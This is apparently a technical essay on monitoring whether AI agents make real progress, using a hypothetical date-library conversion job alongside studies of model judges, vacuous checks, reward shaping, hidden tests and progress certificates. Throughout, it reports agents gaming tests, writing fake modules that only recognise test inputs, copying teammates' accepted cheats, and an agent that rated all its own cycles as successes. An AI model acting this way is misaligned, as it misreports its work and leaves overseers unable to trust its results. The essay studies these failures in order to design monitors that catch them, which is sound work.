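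The outside evaluator had told the agent how many signups each change gained or lost, and this extra information might explain why the agent did better. In three further runs, the evaluator gave only its verdict on each change. Final signups averaged 110 (range 104–122), compared with 113 (range 92–130) when the agent also received the numbers. Most of the benefit seems to have come from rolling back the bad changes, though three runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect of the numbers.

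### How much the experiment supports

The outside evaluator has a perfect record by definition, because it accepted a change when simulated signups rose, and Park and Choi counted an acceptance as an error when simulated signups had not risen. They acknowledge this and base their argument on the other two evaluators' errors.

Those errors depend on a simulated market with four features and weights that its designers chose. If the simulated visitors had liked testimonials, the agent and the judge would both have looked better. Park and Choi reply that most plausible ideas also fail to help in real website experiments, which makes the direction of the result believable but not its size. The experiment is also a small pilot with one agent, one judge and one main task. Park and Choi also changed the definition of an error after drafting their plan. The draft counted only changes with exactly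 zero effect, and under that definition all three evaluators made no errors. Counting harmful changes as well is sensible, and they report results under both definitions.

Signups are also only a proxy for what a business wants. One of the three improvements the judge rejected was the removal of a verification step. The judge's stated reason was that the change would only add unverified signups. The simulator counted this rejection as a mistake, but a real company might well have rejected the change too.

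Outside a simulation, an evaluator that accepts only immediate gains would reject some good changes. Real signups arrive late and vary by chance, so a good change can look bad for a week. In the conversion job, such an evaluator would roll back the date library replacement as soon as a module failed.

The idea for the experiment came from a real web service that an agent had run for about six weeks. The agent judged its own cycles, and a cycle counted as a success if it produced a new way of analysing the business. The agent evaluated 57 of the 61 cycles and accepted them all. Over the same period, visits, signups, payments and search listings stayed at zero or flat. At one point the agent recognised that nothing was moving, but even that could count as a new analysis. The operators then changed the rule to reward real results and had a separate program enforce it. In the next cycles, the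 agent turned from analysis to releasing things. This is one case without a control, and both changes came together, so we can't tell which mattered, though the original rule would have been a bad one whoever applied it.

### Poor judgement or missing information

A judge can miss a failure because it misinterprets the evidence, which calls for a better judge, or because it lacks the evidence, which calls for better access. Advani favours the first explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored no better when it also received the full task specification, with the expected actions and grading criteria, and Advani concludes that the judges "do not lack information, they fail to use it". Park and Choi favour the second explanation because a judge in their study went from frequent errors to none when success became visible.

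Neither experiment separates the two completely. Park and Choi's visible task was also much easier, because checking five listed requirements takes less judgement than predicting how visitors will behave. A cleaner test would have kept the signup task and shown the judge the simulator's formula. Advani's judges were mostly old models, so their failure to use the specification may not carry over to current ones.

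*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) comes closer to separating them. The test inserted one fault into each of a set of correct runs of a simulated support desk, so every faulty run had a correct twin. Some faults left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged their correct twins just as often because the text it read was identical. When the judge could see every step but had to assess only the reply, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their twins. When it was told to check each step, the difference was 100 points. To tell every pair apart, the judge needed both to see the steps and to be told to check them. The experiment used one fairly small model and scripted runs with a single fault each, which are easier to judge than real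 ones.

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) report the best results for model judges in *EvilGenie*. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems and left the tests where the agents could read and edit them. Some agents cheated, for example by writing the expected answers into the program. A judge then read the problem and the submitted code. On problems with a clear right answer, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude model made no errors, and GPT-5 raised one false alarm. The judges did better than extra tests hidden from the agents. Three of Claude's solutions passed all of the hidden tests with shortcuts that don't solve the problem in general.

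This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because its 308 submissions contained only 12 confirmed cheats, and only about four of those were on the problems with clear answers. People reviewed mainly the submissions that some method had flagged, so a cheat that every method missed would not count against any of them. Gabor and colleagues also expect detection to be harder in larger programs and cite other work in which judges did worse on them.

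Still, the result fits with the others. An answer written into a short program is visible in the code, so a competent judge can find it. The two cheats that GPT-5 missed both involved a problem with a faulty test. The judge could not see the tests, so a program written to match the faulty one could look like an honest mistake. *OpenComputer* (2026) found a similar limit for agents that operate desktop software. A program that read the software's exact state agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a model judge that worked from the record of the run agreed on 95. According to the paper, the judge did worse because it saw only part of the evidence and had to infer the rest.

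Missing information limits how accurate a judge can be, however good the model, and judges often fall short of that limit because they use the information they have poorly. Advani's judges had the information they needed but mostly failed to use it, and newer models may well do better. Park and Choi's files did not determine how the simulated visitors would react to a testimonial, so even a better judge could only have guessed their reaction more accurately, not known it.

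Most of these tests check only whether a finished run succeeded. Judging progress during a run is a larger task. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which covers agents that use a computer, the judge has to identify which subgoals the agent is working on at every step, then decide whether they are feasible at that point and whether the step advances or completes them. A run can have hundreds of steps and tens of subgoals. If the judge picks the wrong subgoals at a step, its answers about feasibility and progress at that step also count as wrong.

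In the conversion job, a judge that reads only the agent's summary learns that module 9 passes its test, which is true even though the module is fake. A judge that reads the code can see that the module only recognises the test's inputs. But if nobody has run both the old and new programs on the company's own records, the judge can't tell from the code or the log whether module 7 treats the dates in those records as the old program did.

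## How a monitor can be satisfied when nothing is achieved

Suppose the company's old program reads the two-digit year 45 as 1945. The agent could write a module 7 that does the same, or one that reads it as 2045. If no test includes such a date, both versions pass, and a monitor that records only test results has the same record for both. Only one version brings the company closer to a working program, but the monitor can't tell which, however much computing power it has.

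### Two runs with the same record

Let s be the complete state of the agent and everything it can affect, g(s) the part of that state the goal depends on, and o(s) the part the monitor observes. In the example, g(s) includes how each module treats every record the company has, while o(s) includes only the test results. A monitor is a rule M that turns the observations so far, o(s₀), o(s₁), …, o(sₙ), into a verdict.

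Suppose two runs produce the same observations at every step, but g advances in only one of them. M gets the same input from both runs, so it returns the same verdict. "Progress" is wrong about one run and "no progress" is wrong about the other, so M can avoid an error only by giving no verdict. Guessing doesn't help. If M reports progress with probability p, it does so for both runs, so it is wrong about the idle run with probability p and about the useful one with probability 1 − p. The two error rates add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss.

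The converse also holds. Suppose that, for every record of observations, g advanced either in all the possible runs that produce that record or in none of them. Then a table could list the right verdict for each record, although there may be no program that can compute those verdicts. So a correct rule exists exactly when the observations determine progress. If they don't, the company has to let the monitor observe more or make some of the runs impossible. Using a more capable model on the same observations doesn't help, which is why Mohammadi's judge flagged faulty runs and their correct counterparts equally often when it read only the request and the reply.

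### Six weak specifications

Useful and useless runs often leave the same record because the specification counts something both can produce. In the following examples, seven of the company's modules still need converting, and the agent converts none of them.

The simplest case is irrelevant change. Let the state be a pair (m, c), where m is the number of modules left and c is a counter, such as a version number in a file. An agent that only adds 1 to the counter goes through (7, 0), (7, 1), (7, 2) and so on. It never breaks a rule that requires every state to be new, although m stays at 7.

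An agent can also undo work and redo it. If it breaks a module and repairs it on alternate steps, m goes 7, 8, 7, 8. After 100 steps, a monitor that counts repairs has counted 50, though the job has only twelve modules.

Many agents keep their own task list, and a monitor might track the share of items done. Suppose ten of 20 items are done, and at each step the agent adds a trivial item and completes it. The share rises from 50% to 67% after ten steps and 91% after 90, and keeps approaching 100%, while the ten items that were open at the start stay open. An agent can produce a similar effect by splitting an open item into ten parts, completing the nine easy ones, such as opening a file, and then splitting the tenth in the same way. If it repeats this indefinitely, a monitor that counts completions adds nine every round.

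Partial credit allows ever smaller gains. If the monitor measures the work left in fractions of a module, the measure could go 7, 6½, 6⅓, 6¼ and so on. It falls at every step but never reaches 6, so the agent never finishes another module.

The definition of "done" can also become weaker during the run. If the monitor reads the completion criteria from a file and the agent deletes the seven it hasn't met, the number of unmet criteria falls to zero. The change may be small and well meant, as when someone limits a test to records without dates while the agent replaces the date library, then forgets to restore the full test. A weaker definition still accepts everything the old one did, so no earlier verdict of "done" changes, and later verdicts look the same although they mean less.

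The last weakness is a requirement that holds because the situation it covers never comes up.

### Requirements that hold because nothing happened

The property "every request is eventually answered" holds for an agent that receives no requests, even if it receives none because nobody connected its inbox. Researchers call this vacuous satisfaction.

Researchers first studied this problem, called vacuity, in model checking, where a program checks a design against a formula for all its possible runs. When the formula fails, the program can show a run that violates it, but when the formula holds, most tools give no evidence. Kupferman and Vardi's *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* argues that a successful check should be questioned too, because the formula or the model of the system may contain an error. The paper builds on a method by Beer and colleagues. The basic idea is to change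 part of the formula and check it again. If □(request → ◇answer) still holds after we replace "answer" with something impossible, the answers did not affect the result.

A runtime monitor has only one run to check. To detect vacuous satisfaction in a single run, *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) replaces the requirement with the claim that its precondition never happens. If the run satisfies that claim, it satisfied the original requirement only vacuously, because nothing triggered it. For example, if the requirement is that every request be answered on time, a monitor can count requests, since a run with no requests can't have late answers. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) extends the idea from single runs to learned policies, which are rules, acquired by training, that a program uses to choose actions.

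If an agent's job is to convert modules, the condition "no converted module fails its test" is true before the agent has converted anything, and it is also true if the agent deletes its work. Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for checks of this kind in 57 agent loops from their own published catalogue and found 47 such checks that had passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations. It used the same reference list to build its search pattern and to validate the results, so it never examined an invented case from a law report that wasn't on the list.

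They distinguish this from self-attestation, where the work exists and the criterion is strict, but the agent being judged supplies the value that the check uses. A test that compares module 9's output with a file of expected outputs would have this flaw if the agent had written the file. Requiring the work to exist fixes a vacuous check but not a self-attested one.

### What a whole-number rank rules out

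Suppose the rank is the number of unmet criteria or open items, and the monitor raises an alarm at any step where the rank doesn't fall. Nobody can then increase the rank unnoticed.

| Weakness | What the monitor does |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant change | Raises the alarm at the first step, because the rank stays the same |
| Work undone and redone | Raises the alarm when the agent breaks the module |
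| A growing or finely split list | Raises the alarm, because the number of open items doesn't fall |
| Ever smaller gains | Raises the alarm, because there is no whole number between 6 and 7 |
| A weakened definition of done | Nothing: deleting criteria lowers the rank |
| A vacuous requirement | Nothing: the rank is zero from the start |

The proof that such a run must end also limits sham work to at most as many steps as the starting rank. The company could let the agent split items if it gave each item a whole-number size and required every piece to be smaller than the item it came from. The agent could then split an item of size 3 into any finite number of pieces, but those pieces could go through at most two more rounds of splitting. The number of items would stay finite and the run would still end.

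The last two rows of the table lead to false finishes, where the rank is zero and the goal is unmet. Let f(s) be the number of modules that fail their tests, and h(s) the number that don't do what the old program did. If f keeps falling, the run must end, but f = 0 proves that h = 0 only if f never underestimates h. Tests can underestimate it. If the tests are correct, every module that fails is wrong, but a wrong module can pass, so f is at most h. An agent could fake all twelve modules in twelve steps, lowering f each time without triggering an alarm, and finish with f = 0 and h = 12. A proof checker errs toward overestimating h, because it counts every module without a valid proof as unfinished, including some that work.

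### Paying for gains and charging for losses

Designers of reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error from numerical rewards, have long had trouble with measures of progress. If the only reward comes at the goal, a system may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards along the way, called shaping rewards.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. According to a passage quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the learner for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres around the starting point. It earned rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost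 nothing on the rest.

Klassen's slides give a smaller version with numbers. The agent loses 1 point for each step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, the agent earns 3 − 2 = 1 point by stepping forward and then back. Going back and forth for long enough then earns more than reaching the goal.

The solution comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and set the extra reward for moving from s to s′ to

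F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Without discounting, γ is 1, so a step that raises the potential by 3 earns 3 points and a step that lowers it by 3 costs 3. As lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain, the aim is to stop cycles from paying. Around a cycle, the extra rewards are

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0,

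because each potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. In Klassen's example, a step forward and a step back now cost 2 points, just as they did before the designer added anything.

Ng and colleagues proved that extra rewards of this form never change which policies are best. Let Q(s, a) be the expected future reward for taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The extra rewards subtract Φ(s) from this value for every action available in s, so the best action stays the best. They also proved that any other shaping reward changes the best policy in some environment.

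A monitor can score an agent in the same way, by the change in the number of passing modules at each step. An agent that breaks and repairs module 3 fifty times would score 0, whereas counting only repairs would give it 50. The theorem holds even for a badly chosen potential because the learner still receives the original reward for reaching the goal, but a monitor usually has only the potential. If that potential is the number of passed tests, a fake module 9 scores as much as a real one, and nothing later corrects the score.

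### Unhackable proxies

We would like to know which proxies an agent can safely pursue. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a strict definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π by the true measure, and J₂(π) its expected total by the proxy. The two measures are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

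Switching from π′ to π would then improve the proxy but worsen the true result. If no such pair of policies exists, the measures are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's policy is a fixed choice of rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. By the same reasoning, if all twelve modules had equal value and passing a test always meant that a module worked, the company could leave one module untested but not two. With two untested modules, converting one tested module would score higher than converting both untested ones.

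Even the proxy for two rooms fails once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only half the time. It averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true measure. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which gives 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true measure. The first policy therefore scores higher on the proxy even though it does worse on the true measure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is almost always possible. If the agent can choose its actions with any probabilities, two measures are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that act almost without randomness. With a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true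 measure, but it may not be useful.

They call their own definition "arguably too strict" because it counts any reversal between two policies, even ones that no agent would ever find. A hackable proxy doesn't have to lead to hacking. In one set of experiments they cite, optimising a flawed proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) offers a looser definition, which starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns. Designers can sometimes rule this out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that the best policy for its repaired proxy does at least as well as the base policy.

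Under the looser definition, though, an agent that achieves nothing useful but does no harm may do no worse than the base policy, so it wouldn't count as hacking. A progress monitor that used this definition could miss the lack of progress.

### Honest drift and optimisation

A false finish can happen without any attempt to beat the monitor. In honest drift, the agent works on the task as it understands it and fixes some of the errors that the checks reveal, so the errors that remain are mostly in places that nobody checks. The testimonials that lowered signups in Park and Choi's experiment were an example, since the agent couldn't see the signups. In optimisation against the monitor, by contrast, training, a search through many candidates or the agent's own planning selects behaviour for its score on the monitor.

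The difference affects how far past results can be trusted. If agents only drift, the share of bad work that passed the monitor last month is a reasonable guide to next month's share. Under optimisation, that share can grow as the agent gets more attempts or becomes more capable. Skalse and colleagues describe experiments in which the proxy and the true reward at first rose together, but the true reward then collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

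An agent can get bad work past an imperfect check just by retrying. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5% of bad attempts, and an agent that can't write a correct module keeps submitting different bad ones. The chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that false acceptances accumulate like this whenever a harness allows retries against the same check.

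The people who write the checks can also fit them too closely to the failures they already know about. Bhardwaj and colleagues used certain kinds of deliberate damage to guide repairs to their faulty checks, then tested the repaired checks on 209 pieces of work damaged in the same ways. The checks accepted none. When they introduced new kinds of damage without changing the checks, the checks accepted 23.3% of the damaged work.

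### Visible and hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far passing tests can diverge from producing working software. Its 30 programming tasks ranged from a data-format parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Coding agents could run visible tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features, as real use would. For a database, the visible tests checked joining tables and grouping rows separately, but a hidden test might require both in one query. The written specification covered everything in the hidden tests, and a reference program passed both sets.

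The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the gap between their visible and hidden scores grew with the size of the task. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Task size predicted the gap only roughly (R² = 0.21), and stronger models had smaller gaps.

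A large gap between visible and hidden test scores can arise in different ways. In one run on the C compiler task, an early candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search program managing the run instead chose a later candidate that looked up stored answers to the visible tests, passing 97% of those and none of the hidden ones. This gap came from optimisation, because the search kept whatever scored highest. On the database task, an agent wrote separate code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. The resulting program passed every visible test and 35% of the hidden ones, but Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate. Such unintended failures were much more common than deliberate exploits.

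Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking. That seems too broad, since some agents probably failed the combined tests because combining features is hard. When they added combined tests to the visible set, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others, which suggests that difficulty explains part of it. The cause makes little difference to someone relying on a monitor to judge a single result, because either way the software didn't work even though its visible test scores suggested it was nearly finished.

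They also tested a 186,000-line compiler that Claude had written under human supervision and developed against a different, much larger test suite. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Almost all of the gap came from invalid programs that the compiler should have rejected but compiled. The suite used in its development contained only valid programs, so nobody had checked that requirement.

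An earlier study by the same group, included in the paper, followed the gap over time. Agents tried to speed up small pieces of code for graphics chips. They could measure the speed of each piece alone, while a hidden test measured how fast a complete model trained with it. In 73.8% of cases, the visible measure improved and the hidden one didn't. The difference between the two success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100. These figures show that a visible score can keep rising long after useful progress has slowed. They don't measure cheating, because some of these agents may have made a real improvement too small to affect the whole system.

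### Cheating that spreads between agents

In a team, the monitor's verdicts can change what agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem in which one visible test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions prohibited writing code to fit particular test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent that passed all the tests had therefore only appeared to finish the task.

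In most of the experiments, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Code that passed the visible tests was automatically labeled "accepted". The main results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |

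The first-round figure was largely due to a single sentence describing how the monitor worked, which told teams that any code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when they received that sentence. Among team agents that didn't receive it and had an empty record, 4 of 68 cheated.

Rejecting a cheat gave only partial protection. When another model reviewed the code, it approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated too. Vaid suggests two explanations, and both probably contribute. One is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. The other is that the code shows agents a method that passes, which would explain why so many still copied it after that line was added.

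Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70% against 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference mostly disappeared (39% against 32%).

Vaid planted one cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours, without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but only to 12% when honest agents posted warnings. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

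The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every problem had a test that honest code could not pass. Honest code can pass most real tests, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary work. But if the company's agents can read one another's accepted modules, the number of fakes that pass when each works alone is a poor guide to how many will pass when they work as a team.

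## Building a progress certificate for one task

An agent can lower a badly chosen count without doing any work, so the company has to decide what to count before the agent starts. It lists the twelve modules, writes their acceptance tests, and stores both on a computer that the agent cannot reach. After each action, a monitor on that computer copies the agent's files, runs all twelve tests on the copy, and counts the modules that don't pass. This count is the rank, which starts at 12.

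The monitor also has a clock that counts the actions since the rank last fell. If the clock reaches 40 while the rank is above zero, the monitor raises an alarm, and the harness stops the agent and calls a person. Suppose for now that the monitor also raises the alarm if the rank rises. By the earlier calculation, either the rank reaches zero or the alarm sounds within 12 × 40 = 480 actions.

The certificate is the record that supports this count. Whenever the rank changes, the monitor stores the test results with the exact version of the files, so anyone with the tests can rerun them. If the rank fell to 7 at action 190, the company can show at action 200 that five modules pass and that the run has at most 40 × 7 − 10 = 270 actions left, but it can't show that the agent will finish.

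Computing such a measure at every step is practical. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by rerunning a task's acceptance checks after every turn and rewarding any rise in the share that pass. A turn that only reads data earns nothing, and one that breaks a check loses points. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) ran hidden tests in a separate container on coding agents that each handled 20 requests in a row. A typical check took 16–17 seconds and about a tenth of a cent of computing. At that rate, 480 checks would cost about 50 cents but take more than two hours, so the monitor should skip the check after actions that change no files.

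### Allowing for broken modules

An alarm at the first broken module would be too strict. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta tested broke something that had passed in 23–43% of attempts at a chain of 20 requests, depending on the model. In *TensorBench* (2026), 16–37% of agents' patches broke at least one existing test. If the company's agent needed one patch per module and the *TensorBench* rates carried over, about two of the twelve patches would break something at the low end and more than four at the high end.

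Suppose the company lets passing modules fail again at most three times in total. Each failure adds one to the rank without restarting the clock. The rank starts at 12 and rises by at most 3, so it can drop at most 15 times, and the bound becomes (12 + 3) × 40 = 600 actions. If each failure restarted the clock, the bound would be 18 × 40 = 720, and an agent near its deadline could gain time by breaking a module.

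A single number can track all of this. Let r be the rank, b the number of failures still allowed and c the clock, and define

V = 40(r + b) − c.

An ordinary action adds 1 to c, so V falls by 1. When a module breaks, r rises by 1, b falls by 1 and c rises by 1, so V again falls by 1. When a module passes, the drop in r lowers V by 40, and resetting c raises it by at most 39. V therefore falls with every action. It starts at 600 and can't drop below zero before the run ends, so it is a ranking function for the monitored run.

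| Action | Event | r | b | c | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | 12 | 3 | 0 | 600 |
| 30 | Module 1 passes | 11 | 3 | 0 | 560 |
| 50 | Work on module 2 breaks module 1 | 12 | 2 | 20 | 540 |
| 65 | Module 1 passes again | 11 | 2 | 0 | 520 |
| 105 | No other module has passed, so the alarm sounds | 11 | 2 | 40 | 480 |

### Keeping the best state

The monitor could instead restart the clock only when the rank reaches a new low, which keeps the bound at 480 no matter how many modules break. The harness could also save a copy of the files at each new low.

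The best-state rule is stricter about time but more lenient about damage than the rule with three allowed failures. Suppose the agent reaches rank 5, breaks a module, and repairs it 30 actions after reaching that rank. Under the best-state rule, only a new low restarts the clock, so the agent has ten actions left to reach rank 4. Under the three-failure rule, the repair restarts the clock and the agent has 40. However, the three-failure rule stops the agent at the fourth failure, while the best-state rule lets it break and repair modules as often as it can within the 40 actions.

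A saved copy of earlier files is useful under both rules because the latest files may be worse when the alarm sounds. The harness should also keep the latest files, since they may contain a half-finished repair that several modules need.

The saved copy has to be a single version of the whole program. If the monitor permanently ticked off each module once it passed, and converting module 7 broke module 3, all twelve could end up ticked even though no version passed all twelve tests. Cuadron and Gupta found that agents passed the last request's tests in 84–94% of the chains of requests that reached the end, but 29–55% of those chains still failed a test from an earlier request. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) therefore advises agents to run the tests of earlier tasks before they declare a new one done.

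### What the certificate assumes

The limit of 600 actions depends on the monitor counting correctly and the harness stopping the agent when the alarm goes off, but not on the quality of the tests or the honesty of the agent. A falling rank means that the company is getting a working program only under further assumptions.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| The tests capture the goal | The rank can reach zero while the new program is wrong, as with the fake module 9 |
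| The monitor reads the true state | It may test an old copy, so the rank describes files that the company will not use |
| The agent can't alter the list, the tests or the monitor | The agent can lower the rank without converting anything |
| 40 actions are enough for each module | The alarm stops an agent that would have succeeded |
| Every action ends | The agent can hang at action 30, and the clock never reaches 40 |
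| A test gives the same result each time on the same files | Chance passes restart the clock, and chance failures use up the allowance |
| The harness stops the agent when the alarm sounds | The run can continue past 600 actions |

Limiting the time for each action and rerunning any surprising test deal with two of these fairly easily. Confirming that the tests capture the goal is much harder. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a solution that had earned a benchmark's reward but violated the acceptance condition stated in the task. Its verifier produced a counterexample that people could run, which is more useful to the company than a low score.

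The figure of 40 should come from data. The agents in Cuadron and Gupta's study typically made between 182 and 739 model calls per chain, depending on the model, or about 9 to 37 per request. A limit of 40 would be generous for some of those models but too tight for others on requests harder than average. *CURA* (2026) sets alarm thresholds from successful runs to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. With a target of 10%, it raised an alarm in 6.6% of successful runs and detected 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the run ended. Such a threshold may be too low for a job harder than the earlier ones.

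### Checks that read the world

A monitor that tests the files directly performs a world-state check, which examines the agent's effects rather than its account of them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent system built around such checks. A manager chooses one subtask and its acceptance criteria, an executor carries out the subtask, and an auditor with read-only access inspects the result. The auditor may use the executor's report to find the relevant files, but the manager marks work as complete only if the auditor has found evidence of it in the environment. If the auditor changes anything, its report no longer counts.

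With the same underlying model, this design raised the pass rate from 52% to 81% on WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks, and from 70% to 77% on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. The executor also started each subtask with a fresh context, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the audits. The auditor is a language model too, and it can misread what it inspects.

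*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) uses executable checks and proves that a run that ends in "done" has met its goal, under three assumptions: a check never passes wrongly, the system can't declare success unless every required check has run and passed, and the checks together imply the goal. The last assumption is the weakest because a language model writes the plan and its checks. In one case, the goal required a file named hello.py but the plan checked for hellopy.py, so the agent failed the task even though it satisfied the plan.

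In the main test, Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 10 of 1,050 runs, compared with 263 for StateFlow, a similar system without enforced checks. But it succeeded in only 85 runs, compared with StateFlow's 293. In most of its other runs, an audit rejected the plan and the run ended before the agent had done anything. A fairer comparison is the share of success reports that were false, about 11% for Goal-Autopilot and 47% for StateFlow. Goal-Autopilot solved none of the 50 tasks taken from real software projects, and all five of its success reports on them were false.

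World-state checks are harder to apply when an action's effect is outside the agent's computer. Zhong and Zhu point out that a tool's acknowledgement of a request doesn't verify that the request took effect. If an agent orders parts and the supplier's website replies "request received", the monitor still has to look up the order in the supplier's records.

### Evidence-carrying termination

Some tasks end in an answer rather than a changed file. *When May an Agent Stop?* (Liu, 2026) proposes Evidence-Carrying Termination (ECT), which lets an agent finish only if it can trace every part of its answer to recorded evidence. Suppose the task is to report shop 14's sales for March and how much they rose from February.

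The task contract, which the agent can't write or change, lists the required parts of the answer, here the March total and the rise. For each part, it specifies how many pieces of evidence the agent must cite, which shop and dates the evidence must cover, which calculations are allowed, and the acceptable rounding error. The rise, for example, must be the difference between two sales figures for shop 14, one from each month.

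The evidence ledger holds a receipt for every tool call. Each receipt identifies the task, the call and the tool, and records whether the call succeeded, what the result covers and where in the reply the value appeared. It also stores hashes of the request and the reply, so a later change to either would be detectable.

The certificate is the agent's proposed proof that it may stop. It includes fingerprints of the task and the ledger, which tie it to this run. It also lists claims, each giving a part of the answer, its value, the receipts that support it and the calculation. For instance, the agent might claim that the rise is 300, citing receipts 4 and 5 and the operation "difference".

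An ordinary program then checks the certificate:

- The fingerprints match this task and this ledger.
- No required part is missing, and there are no forbidden extras.
- Every cited receipt exists, belongs to this task and comes from a successful call.
- The receipts cover the right shop and dates, and there are as many as the contract requires.
- The contract allows the calculation, and repeating it gives the claimed value.

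If any check fails, the program returns the reason and the agent must continue. If sales were 940 in February and 1,240 in March, a claimed rise of 310 fails the last check.

Liu tested ECT on 48 invented tasks of six kinds: looking up a value, adding values up, ranking them, comparing dates, combining levels of a hierarchy, and recognising that data are missing. Each task had one correct version and eight faulty ones.

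| Fault | How it could look in the sales task |
|---|---|
| False completion | The agent declares that it has finished but makes no claims |
| Irrelevant evidence | The receipt belongs to shop 15 |
| Hidden tool error | The call appears to succeed, but the reply contains an error |
| Wrong scope | The figures are for April |
| Missing part | The agent leaves out the March total |
| Altered value | The agent retrieves the right figures but reports 310 |
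| Forged reference | The agent cites a receipt that doesn't exist |
| Stagnation | The agent repeats a query when another would work |

On the 36 tasks kept for the final test, ECT blocked all 288 faulty versions from finishing and accepted all 36 correct ones. The main comparison, a "termination critic" from existing agent software, allowed 252 of the faulty versions to finish. A language model that read the full record allowed 56 but also blocked 18 of the 36 correct versions. ECT's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Liu designed the faults to match the requirements that ECT checks. The critic also used simple built-in rules for every case and never called a model.

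A second study is more informative because agents could continue working after a refusal. It used 24 new tasks, each with one starting point where the evidence was complete and another where some was missing. The main results cover 22 of the tasks, with three runs from each starting point.

| Stopping rule | Stopped too early (of 66 incomplete starts) | Finished with support (of all 132 runs) | Failed to accept complete evidence (of 66) |
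|---|---|---|---|
| ECT | 0 | 97 | 0 |
| Critic with its usual controller | 40 | 92 | 0 |
| Critic alone | 47 | 84 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 18 | 64 | 21 |

ECT therefore prevented early stops without reducing the number of supported answers. It used about 4,700 more tokens per run than the critic and its controller, at an extra cost of a quarter of a cent. On three kinds of fault that the first study had not included, ECT never stopped early in 18 runs, while the controller stopped early in six. The tasks were still all small and artificial, and every run used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

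Liu states that ECT shows only that the answer follows from the recorded evidence, not that the evidence is true. The certificate can pass every check even if the sales database is wrong or the program that writes the receipts fabricates them.

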